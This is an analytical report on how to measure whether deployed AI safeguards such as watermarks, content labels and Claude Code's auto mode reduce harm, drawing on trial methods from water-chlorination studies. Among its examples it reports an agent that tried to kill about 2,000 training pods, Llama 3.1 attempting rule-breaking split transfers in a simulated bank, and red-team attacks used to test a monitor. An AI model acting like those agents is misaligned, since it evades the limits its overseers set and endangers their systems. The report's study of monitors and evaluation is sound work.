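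Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators before any European legal duty applied. Only 38% had adequate hidden marking, and 8% put adequate visible labels on deepfakes, images that a viewer could mistake for real ones. By June 2026, *AI Watermarking* (2026) still described marking as limited but growing, and most common for images.

The European Union's AI Act now requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a way that software can detect, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Watermarking* (2026) notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, so the audits from August and September took place during the transition.

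Journalists and researchers have tested the platforms by posting AI-made content and counting the labels. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported in *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* (October 2025) that five platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts, or 33%. It repeated the test in March 2026 and reported the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. In the newest test, described in *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) posted 17 images and videos from ten AI tools in September 2026.

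| Platform | Labelled in March 2026, Indicator | Labelled in September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The results suggest progress, but the two tests used different AI tools and the second was small, so Instagram's improvement may be partly an artefact of the testing. YouTube's results for OpenAI content also varied. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models in the March test. In September it missed the one OpenAI video it received.

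Platforms labeled deepfakes in real posts less often than test uploads. The September study also collected 10,722 posts and had experts examine 500 of them. Among posts found by searching for sensitive subjects such as war, floods and politicians, the experts identified 43 deepfakes. Only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 20% to 48%. The experts counted only clear cases, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes, where labels matter most.

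The test uploads kept any marks their generators had added, and 15 of the 17 files contained a detectable one. Someone who wants to deceive people can remove the marks or choose a generator that adds none. Deepfakes found by searching for words such as "deepfake" or "madewithai" were labelled much more often, probably because many of their creators were not hiding anything. Labels are therefore least common on the posts most likely to mislead people.

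The platforms also make AI-generated content harder for one another to detect. When the researchers downloaded their own test posts, most of the original metadata was gone, although Google's and OpenAI's watermarks had survived. Platforms commonly strip metadata to save bandwidth and protect privacy. If someone then reposts the file elsewhere, the next platform has fewer signals to check. TikTok was the only platform that consistently attached its own AI label to the downloaded file.

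### What makes companies adopt safeguards?

A law with penalties can lead companies to adopt a safeguard. Anthropic introduced its text watermark just as the European duty took effect, which suggests that the law influenced its decision, although Google had been watermarking Gemini's text since 2024 without a legal duty to do so. A law also reduces the competitive disadvantage of watermarking, because customers who dislike watermarks have fewer alternatives if every provider must use them. But a legal duty may achieve little when companies decide whether it applies to them and officials rarely check, as Local Law 144 shows.

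Lawsuits can make a company bear more of the harm. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after parents sued it over their son's suicide. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025 after several families had sued. The timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed, but both companies were also under pressure from politicians and the press, so we can't tell how much.

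Fear of lawsuits can also discourage testing, as it seems to have done in New York. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by giving companies legal credit for testing. Under a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027, courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim. Cunningham and Witt note that the same law requires employers to notify candidates but, unlike New York's, does not require audits.

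Public embarrassment may have helped increase labelling. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of AI content in Indicator's second test than in its first. The companies might have improved anyway, since Google had also begun to mark its output more consistently. Concern for reputation can also work against a safeguard, as Anthropic found with its watermark.

Insurers could in theory charge less to companies with good safeguards, as they do for buildings with sprinklers. So far they have shown more interest in avoiding the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Under an exclusion, a company has to pay for the harm itself, which gives it some reason to be careful, but it gets no discount for adopting a particular safeguard.

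Large buyers can make safeguards a condition of purchase. This works best when the buyer is the one at risk. Companies pay for AI systems with data controls, for example, because a leak of customer records would hurt them. Buyers have less reason to pay for protections that mainly help strangers, though procurement rules, such as a government's, could require them to. There is little published evidence on whether such rules have changed the safeguards AI companies offer.

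The people who want a safeguard are not always the ones whose wishes matter to the company. Surveys cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues find that users generally value AI labels and want them on all AI-made content, but the customers who pay for an image generator are the people making the images. The company may still have a reason to mark those images, because AI models can get worse when developers train them on AI-made content, and marks make such content easier to filter out.

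### What have voluntary commitments achieved?

In July 2023 seven leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, protect them from theft and develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images. More companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 of them on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half overall, but 17% for protecting models from theft. A company that kept a promise but said nothing about it would have scored badly, so the true record may be better.

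Voluntary promises to label AI content produced a shared technical standard, C2PA, and billions of labelled posts, but not reliable coverage. Meta helps to run the group that promotes the standard, yet Indicator's March 2026 audit found that it did not seem to be adding the standard's metadata to images and videos from its own AI website. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law on AI transparency, told Indicator that the results showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That is too harsh a description of the whole field, since LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled two thirds of the test posts before European law required generators to mark their output, but it is easier to defend as a judgement on relying on promises alone.

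A newer commitment, the European Commission's voluntary code of practice on marking AI-made content, has more legal weight. According to Nemecek and colleagues, about 190 organisations had signed it by August 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In July the Commission judged the code adequate for meeting the AI Act's requirements, so companies that sign and follow it have a recognised way to show they comply with the law, a benefit the White House promises did not offer.

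The code also commits its signatories to give the public tools for detecting AI-made content. In August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported on a search for such tools at 13 companies that make AI generators. Seven appeared to have none, despite their legal obligations. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images made with its own generator.

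## How can the effect of a deployed safeguard be measured?

A company can offer many safeguards without knowing how much harm they prevent. To find out, it has to observe them in use, in roughly this order:

1. Name the harm and its denominator, which is what to count it against, such as users, sessions or hours of work.
2. Measure coverage and adherence from records of what people did.
3. Measure the miss rate and false alarm rate on real traffic, meaning the requests and actions of ordinary users.
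4. Estimate the harm prevented by comparing people who were offered the safeguard with similar people who were not.

A company that makes only the comparison may not be able to interpret the result. If harm doesn't fall, the company needs usage records to tell whether people had the safeguard on, and the miss rate to tell whether it caught the dangerous cases.

### Naming the harm

Unsafe behaviour must be defined more precisely before it can be counted. When Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026, it had a model grade the severity of harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file, which is easy to undo, scored 0. Deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A separate scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that a deletion the user had ordered would not count as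 the agent's mistake.

Whether a safeguard appears to reduce harm can depend on whether harm is measured per session or per hour. Suppose that with manual approval a session lasts one hour, and 10 in 10,000 sessions end in serious harm. With an automated check, a session lasts three hours, and 15 in 10,000 do. Harm is then 50% higher per session but 50% lower per hour with the automated check. Longer sessions are a realistic assumption, since Anthropic reports that its automated check, called auto mode, lets the agent work for longer without interruption.

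The number of users is usually the best denominator for measuring harm to people. A teenager in crisis who has 50 conversations with a chatbot is one person at risk, and dividing by conversations would make the danger look 50 times smaller. The company should choose its denominator before it sees the results.

### Measuring use from records

Surveys would give a poor estimate of adherence, as they did for chlorine in Orissa. Software companies have an advantage over charities here, because their servers can record for each action whether a safeguard was on.

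Logs should record the setting at each action, not only at the start of a session. Auto mode never approves some actions, such as sending secret data outside the company, so a user who wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Auto mode also hands decisions back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A log of starting settings would count all of these sessions as fully protected. Logs should also show how often users switched the check off just after it blocked something, which is a rough measure of workarounds.

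Response times can help show whether users read approval prompts. A user who clicks half a second after a long command appears almost certainly hasn't read it carefully, although a slow click doesn't prove that the user read anything. No log can show that an employee gave up and took the task to a personal account with another company. A company's own records also can't show coverage across the whole population at risk, because they leave out everyone who uses a rival product.

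### Measuring misses and false alarms

False alarms are fairly easy to count, because every blocked action leaves a record that someone can review. To find misses, reviewers have to search through the actions the safeguard allowed, nearly all of which are harmless.

Suppose a checker examines a million actions and blocks 2,000. Reviewers pick 500 of the blocked actions at random and judge 300 of them dangerous, which implies that the checker blocked about 1,200 dangerous actions and raised 800 false alarms. They then examine 10,000 of the 998,000 allowed actions and find one dangerous action, which implies about 100 misses. The estimated miss rate is 100 out of 1,300, or 8%. But finding one miss in 10,000 is consistent with a total of anywhere from about 3 to about 560, so the true miss rate could be as low as 0.2% or as high as 32%. The false alarm rate is much more certain, at about 0.08%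 of harmless actions.

The reviewers could do better by using a second detector to pick out suspicious actions among those the checker allowed. They would still need to review a random sample of the rest to find cases that both the checker and the detector missed.

Simulated attacks are easier to obtain than real ones, but they don't measure how often a safeguard misses real attacks. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work to test auto mode. Anthropic used the results to strengthen the check, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, so the improvement was not limited to familiar cases. But Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find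 the check's weaknesses.

The number of blocks doesn't show whether a safeguard works. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions included a block, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is effective. But a check that blocked harmless commands at random could produce the same figure.

### Attempted and completed harm

An agent may attempt something dangerous and fail, either because a safeguard stops it or for some other reason. Attempts are evidence of how the agent tends to behave, and completed actions are evidence of how much damage it does.

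Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured both attempted and completed violations in a simulated bank. The rules forbade transfers of more than $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. One version of the simulation blocked forbidden transfers, while another recorded them and let them through. On tasks that required some arithmetic, the language model Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases but completed one in 41%. When the same model could talk but not make transfers, it never recommended breaking the rules.

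The 41% may result from how Yu and colleagues counted the runs. It is exactly half of 82%, as we would expect if they pooled equal numbers of runs with and without blocking and the model behaved the same way in both. Both models in the study are also old, and every task was a bank transfer, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's agents. But the distinction is still useful, because a bank that looked only at completed transfers might conclude that its agent was well behaved and remove the block that was keeping it safe.

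Counting attempts, by contrast, overstates the harm a safeguard prevents. Anthropic reports that its own agent once tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 "pods" (groups of programs running on the company's servers), which would have destroyed training work in progress. Auto mode stopped it, but the user might also have stopped it under manual approval. Suppose a check blocks 1,000 dangerous commands, users would have refused 14% of them, and backups would have undone a fifth of the remaining damage. The check then prevented 688 lasting harms (1,000 × 0.86 × 0.8). Because an agent may also try again after a block, it is safer to count the tasks in which it attempted something dangerous than individual attempts.

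### The system and the person using it

Testing an AI system alone can't show how much more harm people could do by misusing it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. Their uplift ratio is the performance of people with the AI system divided by the performance of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means that the system doesn't improve their performance.

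To evaluate a safeguard, researchers could add a fourth condition in which people use the system with the safeguard active. Suppose 20% of people complete a task using only web search, 30% with an unprotected model, and 21% with a protected one. The safeguard reduces the uplift ratio from 1.5 to 1.05, removing nearly all of the model's uplift. It can't stop the 20% who would have succeeded with web search alone. A test of the model without human participants might have shown only that the safeguard blocks 95% of dangerous questions.

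The system-only condition is still worth having, because the combined result can't be predicted from it. In Bean and colleagues' trial of medical chatbots, for example, the chatbots did far better alone than the people using them did.

For ethical reasons, researchers have to replace dangerous tasks with harmless ones that require similar skills, and nobody can be sure how well the results carry over. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is also unstable when few people succeed unaided. If one person in 100 succeeds without AI and five in 100 succeed with it, the ratio is 5, but one more success in the unaided group would cut it to 2.5. If some people succeed with AI and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the system has given people a new ability, though in a small study it could also be luck.

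They also recommend studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, because overlooking a real danger is worse here than a false positive, the error most behavioural research tries to avoid. A finding of no significant difference is not enough to show safety, so researchers should have to show that any effect lies within limits they set in advance.

### Choosing a comparison group

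Comparing people who choose to use a safeguard with people who don't can mislead, because the users may be more careful than others or may have turned it on because they were already in trouble. Comparing the same people before and after a release avoids this problem, but the model, its users and their tasks can all change over the same period. Random assignment is the best way to make two groups alike, and a company can do it in several ways.

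| Design | How it works | When it is possible | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Chance decides who gets the safeguard | Before release, while nobody knows whether it helps | Some people go without it |
| Staggered release | Everyone gets it, but chance decides who gets it first | When a company can spread the release over weeks or months | The comparison ends when the last group gets it |
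| Group held back | Most people get it, and a small random group keeps the old version for a fixed period | After release, if the remaining risk is mild | A small group gives imprecise results |
| Random encouragement | Anyone can use it, and chance decides who receives a reminder or an offer | When the feature is already available, or withholding it would be wrong | A reminder may change few people's behaviour |

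In the trials of Penda Health's warning tool, investigators assigned clinicians at random. The Bolivian trial of solar disinfection used a staggered release, in which the control communities were due to receive the programme later. Withholding a safeguard from one group is the best way to find out whether its benefit fades, because the comparison can continue after everyone else has it.

OpenAI could use random encouragement to measure the effect of ChatGPT's parental alerts. It could not ethically stop some parents from linking their accounts to their teenagers', but it could send a random half of parents a message explaining how to do it. It could then compare outcomes for the teenagers of parents in each half, including those whose parents ignored the message.

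A company also has to decide whether to assign the safeguard to individual programmers or to whole teams. If it assigns individuals, the protected programmers may prevent damage to files they share with unprotected ones, which would make the safeguard look less effective than it is. Assigning whole teams avoids this problem, and researchers in water trials often assign whole villages for the same reason.

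Before a company lets a filter block anything, it can run the filter silently and record what it would have blocked. This measures false alarms on real traffic without inconveniencing anyone. It does not measure prevented harm, because the filter prevents nothing. It also puts the company in an awkward position if the company sees the filter correctly flag a disaster and does nothing.

### Is it ethical to withhold protection?

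A trial that leaves some people unprotected is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the protection works, a state medical ethicists call equipoise. Placebo trials face a stricter test. As Clasen and Boisson explain, the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research, allows a placebo in place of the best proven treatment only if there are compelling scientific reasons and participants face no risk of serious or irreversible harm. The Orissa trial was a hard case because some families gave up boiling their water. If it had excluded families who already boiled their water, some people might have misreported their habits to join, and the results would no longer have applied to the whole population.

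It is often uncertain whether a new AI safeguard will do more good than harm, so a trial can be justified. A stricter filter for conversations about suicide might prevent deaths, or it might cut off people who were getting some comfort from the conversation. A company that gives such a filter to everybody at once also exposes its users to unknown effects, and it learns less about those effects than it would from a trial. Switching off an established safeguard for people in danger, just to measure what happens, would be much harder to defend.

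Trial designs differ in what they withhold from users. A staggered release only delays protection, and may leave nobody worse off if the company could not have reached everyone at once. If the company instead encourages a random group of users to use the safeguard, the others miss only the reminder. A company can also compare two versions of a safeguard, so that everyone has some protection. If the possible harm is serious, an independent committee should check the results as they arrive and stop the trial once one group is clearly worse off.

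### Two kinds of effect

In any of these designs, some people who are offered the safeguard won't use it, and some who aren't offered it may find it on their own. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcome between everyone offered the safeguard and everyone not offered it, whether or not they use it. The effect among compliers is the effect on people who use the safeguard only if they are offered it.

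Suppose a company invites a random half of its users to switch on a safeguard. Of the invited users, 50% use it and 8 in 1,000 come to harm. Of the others, 10% use it and 10 in 1,000 come to harm. The intention-to-treat effect is 2 fewer harms per 1,000 users. The difference in use is 40 percentage points, so

effect among compliers = intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference in use = 2 ÷ 0.40 = 5 fewer harms per 1,000 compliers

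In a group of 1,000 invited users, about 400 use the safeguard only because they were invited. The invitation changed nothing for the other 600, so both prevented harms must have been among the 400, a rate of about 5 per 1,000.

A company deciding whether to send the invitation to everyone needs the intention-to-treat effect, since that is roughly what the invitation will achieve. The effect among compliers is more useful for judging whether the safeguard itself is any good. It depends on several assumptions:

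- Chance decided who received the invitation.
- The invitation affects harm only by getting people to use the safeguard. A message about parental alerts would break this rule if it led parents to talk to their teenagers about suicide without linking the accounts.
- Nobody does the opposite of what the invitation suggests, for example by refusing the safeguard out of annoyance at being asked.
- One person's use does not protect or endanger anyone else. Clean water breaks this rule, because a healthy family infects fewer neighbours.
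- The records of use are accurate. If the company relied on a survey in which the difference in use appeared to be 80 points, it would calculate an effect of 2.5 per 1,000, half the true figure.

Dividing by the difference in use magnifies the uncertainty along with the estimate, so it doesn't make a weak result stronger. If the data are compatible with anything from 1 extra harm per 1,000 users to 5 fewer, the range for compliers is 2.5 extra to 12.5 fewer. The result also applies only to compliers. Families who ignore every invitation may face greater dangers, and the trial doesn't show how the safeguard would work for them.

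### The Orissa trial reanalysed

A simpler but less reliable method is to compare people who used a measure with those who didn't. *Effect of household-based water chlorination on childhood diarrhea accounting for non-adherence* (White, 2017) did this with the data from Orissa, where the original analysis had found no benefit from chlorine tablets. It set the placebo group aside and compared visits within the tablet group. When the child's water contained chlorine, the odds of diarrhoea were 31% lower than when the family neither reported using the tablets nor had chlorine in the water (odds ratio 0.69, 0.55 to 0.87). When families reported using the tablets but their water contained no detectable chlorine, the odds were 14% lower, a difference that could easily have been due to chance (0.86, 0.66 to 1.12).

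White concludes that chlorination works, and that low adherence may explain why the blinded trial found no effect. But White's comparison of users with non-users doesn't measure the effect among compliers, because tablet use wasn't randomised within the tablet group. The odds of finding chlorine were almost twice as high in the villages as in the city, and village children had less diarrhoea. Chlorine was also more common where the child's carer had some secondary education. After adjustment for these and a few other characteristics, the odds of diarrhoea were still 27% lower where chlorine was found (0.73, 0.58 to 0.93), but the adjustment couldn't account for unrecorded differences. White acknowledges one of these, that families may also have treated their water in other ways.

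The doubt is serious because families in the placebo group who reported using the inert tablets had a similar advantage. A gap as large as the one White found can therefore arise without any chlorine.

We can roughly estimate the effect among compliers by comparing the two groups. Diarrhoea was 5% less common with real tablets than with placebos, and chlorine was present in 32% of samples. If the placebo group used no chlorine and the compliers would otherwise have had average rates of diarrhoea, the fall among compliers was 5 ÷ 0.32, or about 16%. The estimate ranges from a fall of about 66% to a rise of about 41%, so the trial is compatible with both White's 27% and no effect. Because only a third of samples contained chlorine, the trial could not settle the question, and reanalysing its data cannot settle it either.

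### Why rare harms are hard to measure

Many of the most important harms are rare, so a safeguard can seem perfect only because it hasn't been observed for long enough. Suppose a company reviews 3,000 sessions and finds no serious harm. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so 1 in 1,000 is roughly the highest rate that the company can't rule out with 95% confidence. When a review finds no harm, dividing 3 by the number of sessions gives a good estimate of this upper limit.

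Comparing two groups takes far more data. If p₁ is the rate of harm without the safeguard and p₂ is the rate with it, the number of sessions needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 reflects two common choices: an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists and a 5% chance of a false positive if it doesn't. To detect a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, a company needs about 470,000 sessions in each group. It would expect only about 47 harms in the group without the safeguard and 24 in the group with it. Running the test therefore means allowing about 23 harms that the safeguard would have prevented. That may be acceptable if the harm is an afternoon's lost work, but not if it is a death.

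Incomplete use of the safeguard further increases the number of sessions needed. Suppose the safeguard halves the risk for those who use it, but an invitation raises use by only 40 percentage points. The rate in the invited group then falls by a fifth, from 10 to 8 per 100,000, and the company needs about 3.5 million sessions per group.

The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, but sessions by the same person are usually correlated. Someone who works carelessly with an important database is more likely than others to do so again. If each user contributes m sessions and the correlation between them is r, the company has to multiply the required number of sessions by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 50 sessions per user and a correlation of only 0.02, the required number roughly doubles.

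The largest AI companies have enough traffic for such trials. Smaller ones can focus on situations they know to be risky. Where the rate of harm is 1 in 100, detecting a drop by half takes only about 4,700 sessions per group. But the company has to identify risky sessions by a feature that was present before the safeguard could act, such as access to a live database. It can also count more common events that often precede the harm, such as attempted deletions, if it has evidence that the two rise and fall together.

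When harm is rare, grading errors can hide a safeguard's effect. Suppose harm occurs in 1 session in 10,000, and a grader catches every case but also wrongly flags 1 harmless session in 1,000. In 10,000 sessions, it will report about 11 as harmful, of which about 10 are mistakes. A safeguard that halved the true rate would lower the reported number only from about 11 to 10.5, so it would appear to have almost no effect.

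### A comparison of real coding sessions

Anthropic compared its two ways of supervising Claude Code in real use, manual approval and auto mode. Its safety system flagged sessions for review, and a model graded them on the severity scale. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

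This is much closer to real-world use than a benchmark, since users were doing real work in the sessions. But for several reasons, the comparison does not show that auto mode reduced harm by more than half.

Auto mode was optional at the time, so the people who switched it on may have been doing different work from those who kept manual approval. Programmers responsible for important databases may have kept manual approval because they did not trust an automatic check, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The bias could also go the other way, if people chose auto mode to leave the agent alone with large and risky tasks.

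Anthropic studied only flagged sessions and doesn't report how many were flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. At the published rates of 6.3% and 2.4%, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would then have a lower percentage of harmful sessions among those flagged, but a greater number of them. Its advantage would disappear if the system flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. If the system flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, the true advantage would be larger than the published one. Neither percentage includes harm in sessions that the system didn't flag.

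The sessions came only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. Companies with confidential code and valuable databases are probably less likely to agree, and an accident at one of them would do the most damage.

A model did the grading, and Anthropic doesn't report how often human reviewers agreed with it. The grading depended on whether the user had explicitly asked for an action, which is hard to judge when the user approved a command by clicking on a prompt, as happens mainly in the manual sessions. Anthropic also doesn't report the number of sessions or an uncertainty range.

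Comparing by session is probably biased against auto mode. If its sessions are longer, each one has more opportunities for something to go wrong, so a comparison per hour might favour auto mode more strongly.

Auto mode is probably safer than manual approval as people practise it, given the comparison and the experiment in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands. How much safer it is in real use is unknown.

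Anthropic could have measured the effect of auto mode when it made that mode the default. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, while large organisations on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in. Comparing outcomes across these plans would not isolate the effect of auto mode, because the plans have different kinds of customer. If Anthropic had switched a random half of Pro, Max and Team accounts two weeks before the rest, it would have had two similar groups to compare. Both groups would have included people who had already set their own preference, so the switch would not have changed their mode. Dividing the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in their use of auto mode would have given the effect on everyone else.

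### Protecting privacy

Measuring a safeguard on real traffic requires a person or a program to examine what users typed. The most relevant conversations, about suicide, abuse or a company's security, are also the most private.

Asking users for consent respects them but leaves a biased sample, as with the flagged sessions. Software could instead grade every conversation on the company's servers and pass on only totals, so that no employee reads the conversations. The company then depends on the grader's accuracy, which it has to check on a smaller set of conversations that users have agreed to share. Totals can still reveal something about individuals. If a table shows one suicidal user in a small town, neighbours may be able to work out who it is.

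Companies can reduce this risk by hiding small totals or by adding a little random noise to every figure. Noise of about 10 in either direction barely affects a total of 5,000, but it makes a total of 8 meaningless. Both methods therefore lose the most information about rare harms, which are already the hardest to measure.

Much of the harm also happens outside the product. A chatbot company can see that a user mentioned suicide, but not whether that person later went to hospital. To find out, researchers would have to link accounts with medical records, which requires patients' consent and probably an independent body to hold the data. Without that link, a study can measure only what the chatbot did.

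### Who may see the data?

Companies hold nearly all the records needed for these measurements, and they have an interest in the result. In late 2026, two of them gave outside evaluators more access than before.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. The company says it does not publish everything because some of the information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a place to work, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto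 what they publish.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact evidence and removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

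OpenAI followed with a narrower arrangement. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

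Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges the limits of its six-week project. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, takes no payment from OpenAI. Its staff can see transcripts from training and evaluations, but OpenAI has to approve each of them in advance and decides on any request for further access. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. However, it will report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

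In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this was far less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

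Even with generous access, evaluators would not learn how well safeguards protect the public unless they studied that question. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use. Apollo's study of internal use is a kind of field study, but OpenAI's staff are not typical users, and they do not include vulnerable people such as suicidal teenagers who ask for help with their homework.

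An evaluator could help the public a lot by publishing a few basic figures. For the comparison of coding sessions, it could report the number of sessions in each mode, the share that the safety system flagged, and how often human reviewers agreed with the model's grades on a random sample. These figures would not expose any user's code, and they seem unlikely to help a competitor.

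## Does building protection into the default raise its real effect?

To get more people to drink chlorinated water, public health workers can tell them about chlorine, give it away, put it where people collect water, or add it to the supply automatically. Each method leaves the household less to do than the one before. No trial compares all four, and the existing trials took place in different countries and tested the water in different ways, but the differences in use between methods are large.

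### Information and free tablets

*Chlorine Dispensers for Safe Water in Kenya*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that fewer than 10% of households in one part of Kenya used chlorine regularly, despite years of advertising and a price of only about 30 US cents a month. Programmes that bring chlorine to people's homes do better, mainly while someone keeps visiting. Lowe, Prathap and colleagues (2026), in *In-line chlorination for drinking water in rural Odisha, India*, cite a review in which an average of 47% of households adopted chlorination at home, but only 11% did so in studies whose staff visited less than once a month.

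People might keep using free chlorine if they could see its effect on their own children. Akram, Fleischman and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential and Social Learning*, tested this idea in a poor district of Karachi, Pakistan. They randomly assigned 1,800 households to four equal groups. One group got no chlorine, and the other three got free tablets for 15 months. In one of those three, carers also recorded on a paper chart the days their children had diarrhoea, for three months before the tablets arrived and three months after. They could use the chart to compare their children with the average for families who did not use chlorine. In another, carers earned rewards worth about five cents a day for showing empty tablet wrappers.

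Few families used the tablets much. Fieldworkers found chlorine in just over 20% of water samples from these groups while the chart and rewards lasted, and in 13% over the whole study. The rewards stopped having any effect as soon as they ended, and the chart by itself had no lasting effect. But over the following year of monthly visits, families who had the chart and lived within about 20 metres of another family with one averaged about 2.2 positive chlorine tests, 41% more than the average of about 1.6 among families who had only tablets and no such neighbour.

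The neighbours' influence may be real, since Akram and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an earlier trial of the chart. They had planned to study this influence, but not to split it by group in this way, so the result needs another test.

Children's growth improved more than expected from such low use. On an index of height, weight and arm circumference, children whose families had only tablets scored 0.10 standard deviations higher than children in the group without chlorine. The gain was 0.16 for children whose family and a neighbour both had charts. Compared with children in the other families who had tablets or a chart, their extra gain was 0.08, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Akram and colleagues trusted growth more than reported diarrhoea, because carers who record diarrhoea on a chart may notice more of it.

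The 13% figure probably understates use, because the test strips detected only fairly high levels of chlorine, from tablets added within the previous day. However, 37% of carers in the groups with tablets said at the end that they used chlorine, but fieldworkers found it in the water of only 3.8% of those who said so.

### Dispensers

A dispenser is a tank of dilute chlorine beside a well or spring. People add a dose as they fill their containers, and the chlorine mixes in and has time to work as they walk home. In the Kenyan trial, researchers chose communities at random to receive a dispenser, free refills and a local promoter. About 40% of households used the chlorine after three weeks and more than 60% after three to six months. Two years after installation, more than half were still using it, without the frequent home visits that other programmes relied on.

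IPA contrasts this with coupons that households could exchange for chlorine at a clinic. More than 40% of households redeemed them eight months into the programme, but only 20% did at 12 months. A low price therefore can't be the whole reason for the dispensers' success. The dispenser also reminds people to treat their water when they collect it, where their neighbours can see them. But the trial can't separate these advantages from the promoter's work, and redeeming a coupon is a different measure from having chlorine in the water.

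There is less evidence that dispensers improve health. The summary gives no health results from the trial, and GiveWell doubts the very large fall in child deaths reported by a Kenyan study of dispensers. The charity Evidence Action's dispenser programme now covers over 10 million people in Kenya, Malawi and Uganda, but if use is about the same as it was two years into the trial, about five million of them drink treated water.

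### Automatic chlorination

*Effect of in-line drinking water chlorination at the point of collection* (Pickering, Crider and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which staff fitted devices to 100 shared water points in two poor communities in Bangladesh, one in Dhaka and one in nearby Tongi. Half of the devices, chosen at random, added chlorine as water flowed into the storage tank, and the rest looked the same but added vitamin C. Neither the families nor the staff who asked about illness knew which device a water point had.

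Over 14 months, 83% of samples from the treated taps contained chlorine. Carers reported diarrhoea in the previous week for 7.5% of children in the chlorine group and 10.0% in the vitamin group, a ratio of 0.77 (0.65 to 0.91). Families in the chlorine group also spent less on treating illness and gave their children antibiotics less often. The children's weight did not differ between the groups.

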